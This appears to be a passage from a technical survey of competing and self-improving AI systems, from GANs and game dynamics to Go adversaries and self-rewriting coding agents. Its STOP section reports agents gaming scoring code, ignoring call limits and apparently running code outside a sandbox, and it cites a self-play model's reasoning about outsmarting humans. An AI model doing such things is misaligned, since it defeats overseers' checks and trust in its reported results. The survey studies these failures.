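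The traders reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish one another when the price suggested that someone had traded too heavily, much as the pricing programs did. In others, price movements were too noisy for that. A trader that tried a bold strategy and had bad luck underestimated it and seldom tried it again, so the mistake was never corrected. When all the traders shared this bias, they traded cautiously and all earned more. The second route is awkward for competition law because it involves no agreement or threat. In either case, the market price carries less information than it would if the traders competed properly.

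### Rival predictors that divide up the customers

Competition can also change what a predictor is good at. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021) modelled companies whose predictions attract customers, who then supply the data for further training. For example, people use the restaurant recommendation service that suits them, and their reviews improve that service but not its rivals.

In the model, several predictors start with a small random sample of the population. Customers arrive one at a time, and every predictor predicts something about each of them. The customer picks one predictor, and only that predictor receives the right answer. A number α controls how well customers choose. A correct predictor is e^α times as likely to be picked as an incorrect one, so at α = 0 customers choose at random. At α = 2 the ratio is about 7.4, so if only one of four predictors is right,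 the customer picks it 71 per cent of the time.

Small accidental differences in the starting samples grew because a predictor that did slightly better on one group won more customers from it, received more data about it, and improved on it further. In one experiment, four neural networks were trained to recognise five hand postures. When customers chose well, three of the networks came to specialise in one or two postures each, the fourth was split between two, and all four did poorly on the rest. In another experiment, on census data, one network specialised in men and another in women.

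Ginart and colleagues compared this with training on the same number of randomly chosen customers. Competition made the predictors less accurate on the population as a whole. That doesn't necessarily harm customers, since someone who reaches the right specialist may get a better prediction than any generalist would offer. The better customers could choose among predictors, the better the predictions they received. Adding competitors helped customers only up to a point, which was 16 in one version of the posture experiment. With fewer, customers had too little choice, and with more, each predictor had too little data.

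The harm is greatest for people who can't easily find the right specialist. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020) gives the example of a lender that has mostly served white, middle-aged customers and misjudges younger Hispanic applicants who would have repaid. The article calls specialisation inevitable, which is too strong outside the model, because a real lender can buy data or deliberately lend to a wider range of people. The predictors changed only their weights, so they again modified themselves only in the shallowest sense.

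### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Programs rewrote code in competition on 4 August 2016, when seven machines met in Las Vegas for the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised the contest. Each machine defended its own copies of the same set of programs, called services, which it had not seen before. It had to find security flaws in them, repair its own copies, and prove that the flaws still existed in its rivals' copies. People built the machines but could not help them during the 96 rounds.

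In each round, a machine's score for a service was the product of three numbers:

- Availability ran from 0 to 100. It fell if the service stopped working properly, or if a repair made it noticeably slower or larger.
- Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals' copies the machine proved to be flawed.

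Installing a repair took the service offline for a round, so the machine scored nothing for that service during the round. Whether the repair was worth the lost points depended on the rivals. Suppose a machine proves no flaws in its rivals' copies of the service, and its own repair works without slowing the service down.

| What rivals do | Score per round without a repair | Score in the repair round | Score per round afterwards |
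|---|---|---|---|
| At least one proves the flaw every round | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| None ever finds the flaw | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In the first case, the machine loses 100 points to the repair and then gains 100 a round, so it breaks even after one more round. In the second, it loses 200 points that it never recovers. A repair that lowers availability to 90 would lose another 20 points in every later round. A machine that repaired every flaw it found could therefore lose to one that did nothing, and to choose the best policy, a machine had to predict to some extent what the others would discover. Rivals also received a copy of each repaired program and could study it.

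Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with about 270,000 points. Xandra, built by a team from GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, came second with about 262,000. Mayhem stopped working properly partway through the contest and could not repair itself, but its earlier lead was large enough to win. The machines rewrote the programs they were defending but did not change their own analysis and strategy code.

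Mayhem went on to play against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference that week, and finished last of 15.

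## Neural networks trained against one another, 2014 to 2026

Unlike the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge, neural networks that train against each other change only their weights, not their code. Even so, they have produced tactics nobody planned. Their training can also fail to settle, because each network keeps adjusting to a rival that is adjusting to it.

### How a generative adversarial network works

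A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images or other data, with a discriminator, which outputs the probability that its input is real. The two compete much like the networks in predictability minimization.

*Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) writes the objective out in full. With G for the generator and D for the discriminator, it is:

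min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In this formula, x is a real image, z is a set of random numbers, G(z) is the image made from them, and E is an average over many examples. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability of being real. The discriminator is trained to raise V and the generator is trained to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

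Suppose the discriminator gives a real image a score of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. For this pair, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until its image scores 0.6, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

For a given generator, the best discriminator's answer for an image depends only on how common that image is among the real and the generated ones. If it is three times as common among the real ones, the best answer is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. When the generator matches the distribution of the real data exactly, every image is equally common in both sets, so the best answer is always 0.5. This is the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone.

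Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why GANs may not converge in practice. The 2014 proof of convergence assumes that each network can change its output for one image without changing its outputs for other images. But training changes the network's weights, and each weight affects the outputs for many images. According to the tutorial, no theory predicted whether GANs should converge.

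### How these networks fail

A discriminator that is too good can leave the generator with almost nothing to learn from. The discriminator converts a raw score into a probability D that an image is real, and the generator is trained to lower log(1 − D). If D is 0.01 for a generated image, a small rise in the raw score changes log(1 − D) by only 0.01 times that rise, so the generator gets its weakest signal when its images are worst. The usual solution is to train the generator to raise log D instead. This changes by 0.99 times the rise, which makes the signal 99 times as strong, but the game is then no longer zero-sum.

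Mode collapse is harder to fix. The generator turns many random inputs into the same few outputs, such as several views of one dog. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common. In one demonstration that Goodfellow describes, the real data formed several clusters, but the generator produced only one at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

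Goodfellow explains this by the order of play. If the discriminator always responded fully to the generator, the generator would have to match the whole range of real data to avoid detection. If the generator always responded fully to the discriminator, it would do best by producing only the image that the discriminator rated most likely to be real. Ordinary training favours neither order but often behaves like the second.

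Two remedies target this problem. One lets the discriminator compare each image with others in the same batch, so that it can detect when they are too similar. The other, called unrolling, trains the generator against the discriminator as it would be after several more training steps. The discriminator would need tens of thousands of steps to respond fully, but anticipating ten or fewer noticeably reduced the problem in small tests. Both remedies treat only the symptom, and the underlying cycling does not depend on images or even on neural networks.

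### Why two learners may never settle

A game with one number per player is enough to produce it. One player adjusts x to make the product xy small, and the other adjusts y to make it large.

*Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022) points out that matching pennies has exactly this form. Let x measure how strongly the opponent favours heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let y measure the same for the matcher. The matcher's average gain per play is then xy pennies. At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0, so each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

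Now let both players learn by small steps, each following the slope of its own payoff. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, so the first player subtracts a little of y from x. The slope with respect to y is x, so the second player adds a little of x to y. If η is the learning rate and both move at the same time:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

The squared distance from the equilibrium is x² + y². After one step it becomes:

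(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The two terms containing xy cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent per step, and the distance itself grows about 1.6-fold in 100 steps and 12-fold in 500. Each player's step improves its result against the rival's current position, but the two steps together move the players away from the only point where neither could be exploited.

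The players spiral outward around the equilibrium, circling it about once every 63 steps at η = 0.1. When both lean towards heads, the opponent loses and shifts towards tails. The matcher keeps shifting towards heads until the opponent favours tails, then shifts towards tails too. A smaller learning rate slows the outward drift but cannot reverse it, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle at a constant distance. In real matching pennies, probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the spiral would eventually hit those limits and the players would swing between all heads and all tails.

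If the players move in turn, so that the second uses the new x when updating y, the distance stays bounded but doesn't shrink towards zero. At η = 0.1 it stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that people training GANs have mostly updated the networks in turn, even though much of the theory assumes simultaneous steps.

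The xy game is an unusually bad case for convergence because each player's slope depends only on the other player's position. A real GAN's payoffs curve in many directions, and the curvature may help the networks converge or drive them apart. The calculation therefore shows only that sensible learning rules can fail to converge.

### Recurrence and chaos

Circling is normal for a large family of learning rules. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied learners that keep a running total of what each option would have earned. Each learner gives more weight to the options with the highest totals, but a penalty keeps it from putting too much weight on any of them. The family includes versions of gradient descent and standard models of evolution under natural selection.

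They proved that from almost every starting point, the players' strategies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called recurrence. The proof has three main conditions: learning is continuous, with no separate steps; the game is zero-sum; and the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses every option at least some of the time, as matching pennies does. The players may use different penalties, and the result also covers networks of players who each compete with their neighbours.

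The reason is much the same as in the xy game with infinitely small steps. A particular measure of distance from the equilibrium never changes, so the players can't reach the equilibrium or keep moving away from it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares this distance to energy, which stays constant in a frictionless physical system.

If no equilibrium uses every option, the players gradually stop choosing the options that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest. They settle only when the game has a single equilibrium and each player always makes the same choice in it.

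Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that each learner's regret, the average amount by which the best fixed option would have beaten its actual play, shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. A player can therefore have an excellent average record while its strategy keeps cycling, so a good average score is not evidence that a competing system has settled on a strategy.

Two players learning against each other can behave chaotically instead of settling into a predictable cycle. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found this in a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, in which a tie can also favour one of the players. In the zero-sum version, some starting points led to simple paths and others to chaos, where tiny differences at the start grow until the later path cannot be predicted. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) explains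 that the two kinds of path are so finely mixed that nobody can tell beforehand which kind a given starting point will produce.

The result assumes learners whose memory never fades. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) describes it as established that, even between two such learners, ordinary rock-paper-scissors is not chaotic. It reports chaos when three players each played against the other two.

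Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a broader result for learners that move in separate steps, as computer programs do. Their main example is multiplicative weights, in which the learner keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, multiplies it by the step size, and uses the exponential of the result as that option's weight. If heads would have earned 10 pennies more than tails and the step size is 0.1, the weight of heads is e (about 2.7) times that of tails, so the learner plays heads 73 per cent of the time.

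With a constant step size, the set of running totals reachable from nearly identical starts expands exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras measure this by how long two nearby starts take to get twice as far apart, which is at most of the order of 1/η², where η is the step size. In the xy game, for example, the gap between two runs with simultaneous updates grows at the same rate as the spiral. It doubles in about 140 steps at η = 0.1 and about 13,900 at η = 0.01, so a smaller step slows the separation but doesn't prevent it.

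The result holds for many related learning rules, even when the two players use different rules, and for step sizes that shrink slowly. But it describes the running totals, which can grow without limit, and not the probabilities computed from them. The probabilities move away from equilibrium towards the extremes, where a player almost always chooses the same option. Someone who observed only the players' choices might see long stretches of regular play.

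Adding players generally makes learning less stable. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions for each player, and found that the range of settings in which learning settled down shrank to nothing as the number of players grew. Real contests are not random games, so this is weak evidence about any particular one, but it suggests that learning that is stable between two programs may become unstable when a third joins.

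### Averaging and looking ahead

The oldest remedy is to use the average of all strategies so far instead of the latest ones. In the xy game with alternating steps, this average approaches the equilibrium, and the distance between them after t steps shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that with simultaneous steps, the strategies spiral outward so fast that their average also diverges.

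Even when averaging works, it does not guarantee anything about a learner's current behaviour. A learner can be balanced on average and still lose, like a player who strictly alternates heads and tails. To benefit, it has to play the average strategy. This is easy with a coin but awkward with networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not give the average of their outputs.

Another approach changes the step itself. In extrapolation, each player first works out where an ordinary step would take both players. It then returns to its starting point and takes a step using the slope at the predicted position. For the xy game this gives:

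new x = x − η(y + ηx)

new y = y + η(x − ηy)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any η between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

| Type of step | Distance after 100 steps | Distance after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 12.0 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 | 0.08 |

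Extrapolation requires two slope calculations per step. Optimistic steps avoid the extra work by guessing the next slope from the last two, on the assumption that it will keep changing as it just did. The first player's update is:

next x = x − 2η(current y) + η(previous y)

If y has just risen from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, the player acts as though it were already 0.7. This small prediction about the rival's learning is enough to turn the outward spiral into an inward one.

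*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that in games like xy, with any number of variables, the players' latest positions end up near the equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that under somewhat stricter conditions they approach it exponentially fast. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved convergence for a wider class of problems, called coherent, where ordinary steps may fail to converge.

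None of these guarantees covers neural networks in general. When Gidel and colleagues applied methods of this kind to a GAN, two standard measures of image quality improved by 4 to 6 per cent, which is useful but does not solve the problem. Cheung and Piliouras cite work in which optimistic methods settled at points that were not equilibria. As recently as September 2026, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* described the available techniques as practical methods and "not exact saddle solvers", meaning that they are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

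### Training against past opponents

A learner can also avoid chasing its rival's latest move by training against the rival's whole history. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response. If a rival at rock-paper-scissors has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, the player predicts rock with a probability of 50 per cent, paper 30 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, paper has the highest expected score, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points.

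In two-player zero-sum games, the frequencies of the players' choices approach an equilibrium over time, although their individual choices may still cycle.

Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, apply a similar idea to learned strategies. The method keeps a growing collection of strategies and repeats four steps:

1. Play every strategy in the collection against every other and record the scores.
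2. Work out the equilibrium mixture for a player restricted to this collection.
3. Train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection contains only rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper in the collection, the equilibrium mixture is all paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it. A learner that trained only against the latest champion would keep cycling through the three.

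If each new strategy is a best response and the game is finite, the process ends at an equilibrium, though in the worst case it has to collect every possible strategy first. Training a neural network finds a good response, but not necessarily the best one. When training fails to find a winning response, the current mixture may have no weakness, or the search may have missed it. AlphaStar's league included specialist exploiters partly to search for weaknesses more thoroughly.

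### Unplanned tactics in hide-and-seek

Training against a changing rival can also keep producing new problems to solve, as its designers hope. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a small world of walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

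The agents received no reward for using objects. Six strategies nevertheless appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Approximate number of games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into shelters with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | 110 million |
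| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | After box surfing |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The seekers then learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent move itself without touching the ground, and if the agent was holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. OpenAI's announcement described other exploits of the simulated physics, including hiders that forced ramps out of the play area and seekers that used ramps to launch themselves into the air.

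There is strong evidence that box surfing was emergent. The designers supplied the boxes, ramps and movement rules, but they did not intend agents to combine them this way and were surprised when they did. The evidence is slightly weaker for shelters, because they are fairly easy to discover in a world where agents can move boxes and lock them in place.

The sequence also depended on training conditions. It was fairly robust when the layout varied randomly from game to game, but fewer stages appeared with less variation. Training runs that used much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth stage. A new strategy did not always restore its team's score. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

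Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks, such as counting, remembering where objects were, and building. On several tests the agents learned faster or did better than agents without this training, but not dramatically. An impressive sequence of tactics is therefore not good evidence of general ability.

### A hidden weakness in superhuman Go programs

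Self-play can also leave a weakness untouched for years. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo learned the game by playing itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat it.

Each attacking program, or adversary, started from random weights and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It planned its moves by searching through possible continuations, as Go programs normally do. But it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary did.

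The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Because these wins could be dismissed as a scoring technicality, the researchers gave KataGo a rule that prevented harmful passes, which barely affected its strength, and trained a new adversary against the protected version.

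The second adversary exploited a much more serious flaw. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which KataGo did not predict. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Against the unprotected version, the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

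Amateurs could beat both adversaries, although the adversaries beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. This is a cycle of the kind described earlier, at a level of play where some researchers had expected cycles to become rare. The adversaries' weakness also explains how the flaw could survive millions of games of self-play. A strong player would not normally adopt a style that loses to amateurs, so copies of KataGo probably seldom put each other in these positions.

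The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. The main limitation is that KataGo's weights were fixed during the attack, so it could not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues report that the basic flaw persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more systematically: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same attack, which uses a ring of stones.

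This result is discouraging because Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules are exact, an attacker can only place stones or pass, and the programs being defended play far better than people. The result also shows a gap in the guarantee of fictitious play. An equilibrium strategy in Go would have no such weakness, but self-play with neural networks never came close enough to one.

### Language models that train against themselves

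In 2025, researchers applied self-play to the weights of language models. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model both sets problems and solves them. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and each round of training works roughly as follows:

1. As the proposer, the model writes a short program with an input, or new inputs for an existing program.
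2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that contain errors, use unsafe operations or give different outputs when repeated.
3. As the solver, the model has to predict the program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
4. The results in both roles determine how the weights change.

The first type of problem closely resembles the bets in Schmidhuber's 1997 system, but the reward is different. The proposer's reward rises with the solver's failure rate, but is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds. For example, if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75. The proposer therefore gains nothing from impossible problems, and the game is not zero-sum. Rejecting programs with inconsistent outputs also removes the noisy television problem, in which a random source could trap the 1990 controller.

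The trained models did better on standard tests of mathematics and programming, although nobody had given them practice problems. The name overstates the case a little, since the original model had already been trained on human-written mathematics and code. Programs also suit this kind of training because a computer can determine the right answer by running them, so the model cannot reward itself for a confident mistake.

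One version, based on Meta's Llama model, wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to outsmart other intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The researchers highlighted this unexpected output as a safety concern. It is poor evidence that self-play had given the model such a goal, because language models learn from text that contains plenty of similar talk, and a single passage does not show that the model acted on that goal.

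In *SPIRAL* (2025), one language model plays both sides of simple zero-sum games, such as noughts and crosses and a poker game with three cards, and learns from who wins. Its scores on mathematics tests rose even though the games contained no mathematics problems, which suggests that it learned reasoning habits that carry over, such as working through cases. The gain could also come partly from practice at writing longer or better-organised answers.

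Training in the same work compares each result with an average, so that the model learns from doing better or worse than usual. But one side of a game can have an advantage. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first does, so a win from that side deserves less credit. When both sides shared one average, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before it moved, which is a form of collapse. Keeping a separate average for each side prevented this.

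## Agents that rewrite their own code, and judges that change with them, 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, researchers built programs that rewrite their own code without the proof of improvement that the Gödel machine required. These systems use a language model to generate a change, run the new version on test problems, and build on it if it does well enough. The results measure a program's performance only on those problems.

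These systems, from the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 to the Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026, change the code around a language model and leave the model's weights fixed. This code, often called the scaffold, consists of the instructions the model receives, the tools it can use, and the steps that combine its answers.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so it can work on itself. Its score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks.

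The main task was to predict whether a hidden set of positions in a ten-bit string contained an odd number of ones, using example strings whose answers were sometimes wrong. Average results on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver that GPT-4 had developed on this puzzle also beat the original on five other tasks. Scores rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a standard logic problem but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

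Some versions exploited flaws in the scoring code, which divided the number of correct predictions by the number of test strings. One new version returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, and its measured accuracy was over 1,000 per cent, probably because the software compared every prediction with every answer. With 100 strings, that would make 10,000 comparisons. If half of them matched, the accuracy would be 5,000 divided by 100, or 5,000 per cent.

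When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on the number of model calls, selection also favoured versions that ignored the limits, because the extra calls raised their scores. In a separate test, 0.42 per cent of 10,000 improvers written by GPT-4 appeared to run code outside the sandbox, often with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

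The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil everything built on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues keeps an archive instead. It starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. The language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
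3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, further tasks.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few working children, and every agent always has some chance of being chosen. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent's chance is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 10. One that scores 40 per cent and has no children gets a weight of 40, so it is four times as likely to be the next parent.

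The machine ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, a run took about two weeks and the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate, because the system chose its winner partly by its score on those 50 tasks.

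Many of the edits were ordinary software improvements. Later agents could view a few lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. The changes still helped when the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. A stricter test is to move an agent to a benchmark on which it did not evolve. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot improved SWE-bench results only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

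Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with one component removed at a time. When the original agent made every edit, scores rose early and then levelled off, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better editors. When the system kept only its latest working version, one poor edit made later progress harder. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage twice included a child that scored lower than its parent, so a system that discarded such children would have lost that lineage.

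### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent can score well and still produce children that score poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others introduced in 2025, therefore judges a potential parent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity. In practice, it is the total number of tests the clade's members passed divided by the total number they took.

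| Agent | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Own rate | Clade rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 50% | 27.5% |
| B | 40 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 40% | 50% |

In this invented example, B is the better ancestor even though A is the better agent. For each clade, the machine draws a random success rate from those that the results so far make plausible, then chooses the agent whose clade has the highest draw. It does this instead of taking the highest clade rate because a rate based on few tests may be wrong. The draw for a clade with few results can be very high or very low, so that clade still has a chance of being chosen.

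The Huxley machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin machine tests each child on a batch of tasks straight away. Each step of the Huxley machine either creates one child or runs one existing agent on one task, so a weak child need not be tested on a whole batch. Iacob and colleagues used the Huxley machine's settings for most of their own searches. With those settings, the archive has about 63 agents after 1,000 tests.

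A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, this search could do what the original Gödel machine does within its budget if every clade's true potential were known. In practice, the search estimates that potential from a limited number of tests, so it lacks the guarantee that a proof would give. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal.

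### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

Both machines rely on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming probably also gets better at editing itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing itself. Their hyperagents can also edit the part of the program that makes the edits.

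In the main experiment, the agents worked on two kinds of task at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
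| Hyperagents with a fixed editing procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 on papers exaggerates what the agents learned, because the initial agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. A fairer comparison is with an existing paper-reviewing agent, which scored 0.63. Hyperagents also did better than the version of the Darwin machine that people had adapted to these tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the Darwin machine did.

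The hyperagents also changed their editing procedure in ways nobody had specified. Some wrote code to track scores across generations, and others added a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that the 55th version predicted 63 per cent of paper decisions correctly but was too harsh, and that the 64th was better balanced at 61 per cent. Another recorded that the 66th had fallen to 52 per cent and accepted 94 per cent of papers, and attributed this to an overcorrection in the version before it. The next edit set explicit thresholds for accepting a paper. The entries show that scores were volatile, and that a single change to the instructions could turn a harsh reviewer into one that accepted almost everything.

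The researchers tested whether the editing procedure had improved by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, without letting it change further. In 50 rounds, the original procedure produced a median gain of zero. The evolved procedure produced a gain of 0.62 when it started from the original task-solving code. Moving only the evolved task-solving code produced 0.10. This is good evidence that the procedure had become better at improving other code, although here too the starting score of zero came from a formatting failure.

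Earlier experience may mainly help hyperagents improve faster. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting afresh reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Letting the judge change

The tests in all these systems stay the same throughout a run. Some work, such as writing a research paper, has no test that a program can run to tell whether the result is good. For such work, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Iacob and colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised, uses judges built on language models that can change during the search.

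Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task (such as a paper writer), judges (such as a paper reviewer), and an agent that edits all of them, including itself. The search works much as in the Huxley machine, but it proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one judge, which scores the work of every agent until the epoch ends.
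2. Meanwhile, edits to the workspaces produce new judges, the challengers. The system scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the frozen judge if it scores higher. If they tie, the old judge stays.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge.

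The anchor for paper reviewers is conferences' decisions to accept or reject papers, and the anchor for proof graders is human experts' marks. Code reviewers on Polyglot have to match people's decisions about proposed changes to software. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the labels come from running tests, so that anchor does not depend on human judgement.

Erasing the old reviewer's verdicts prevents the system from mixing two standards. Suppose a coder has passed 12 of 20 benchmark tests, and a lenient reviewer has accepted 18 of its 20 patches (proposed code changes). Its combined rate is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. When a new reviewer takes over, the system deletes the 20 verdicts but keeps the 20 test results. The rate falls to 60 per cent, even though the coder has not changed, and stays there until the new reviewer has judged some of the patches.

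Rescoring takes time, so the system rescores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and the intervals between possible judge replacements double. If replacements are possible after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tests, the system rescores at most 15,000 results, less than twice the number of tests. In a trial that did not erase outdated verdicts, they accumulated, the system stopped replacing judges, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

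### A cautious score

The system must compare judges and agents that have taken different numbers of tests. A candidate with 8 successes in 10 tests has a higher success rate than one with 70 in 100, but luck could more easily explain the first result.

The system therefore estimates which success rates are plausible given each candidate's record. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the candidate's true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F after S successes and F failures. The system uses the 5th percentile of this distribution as the score. Under these assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is higher than the score.

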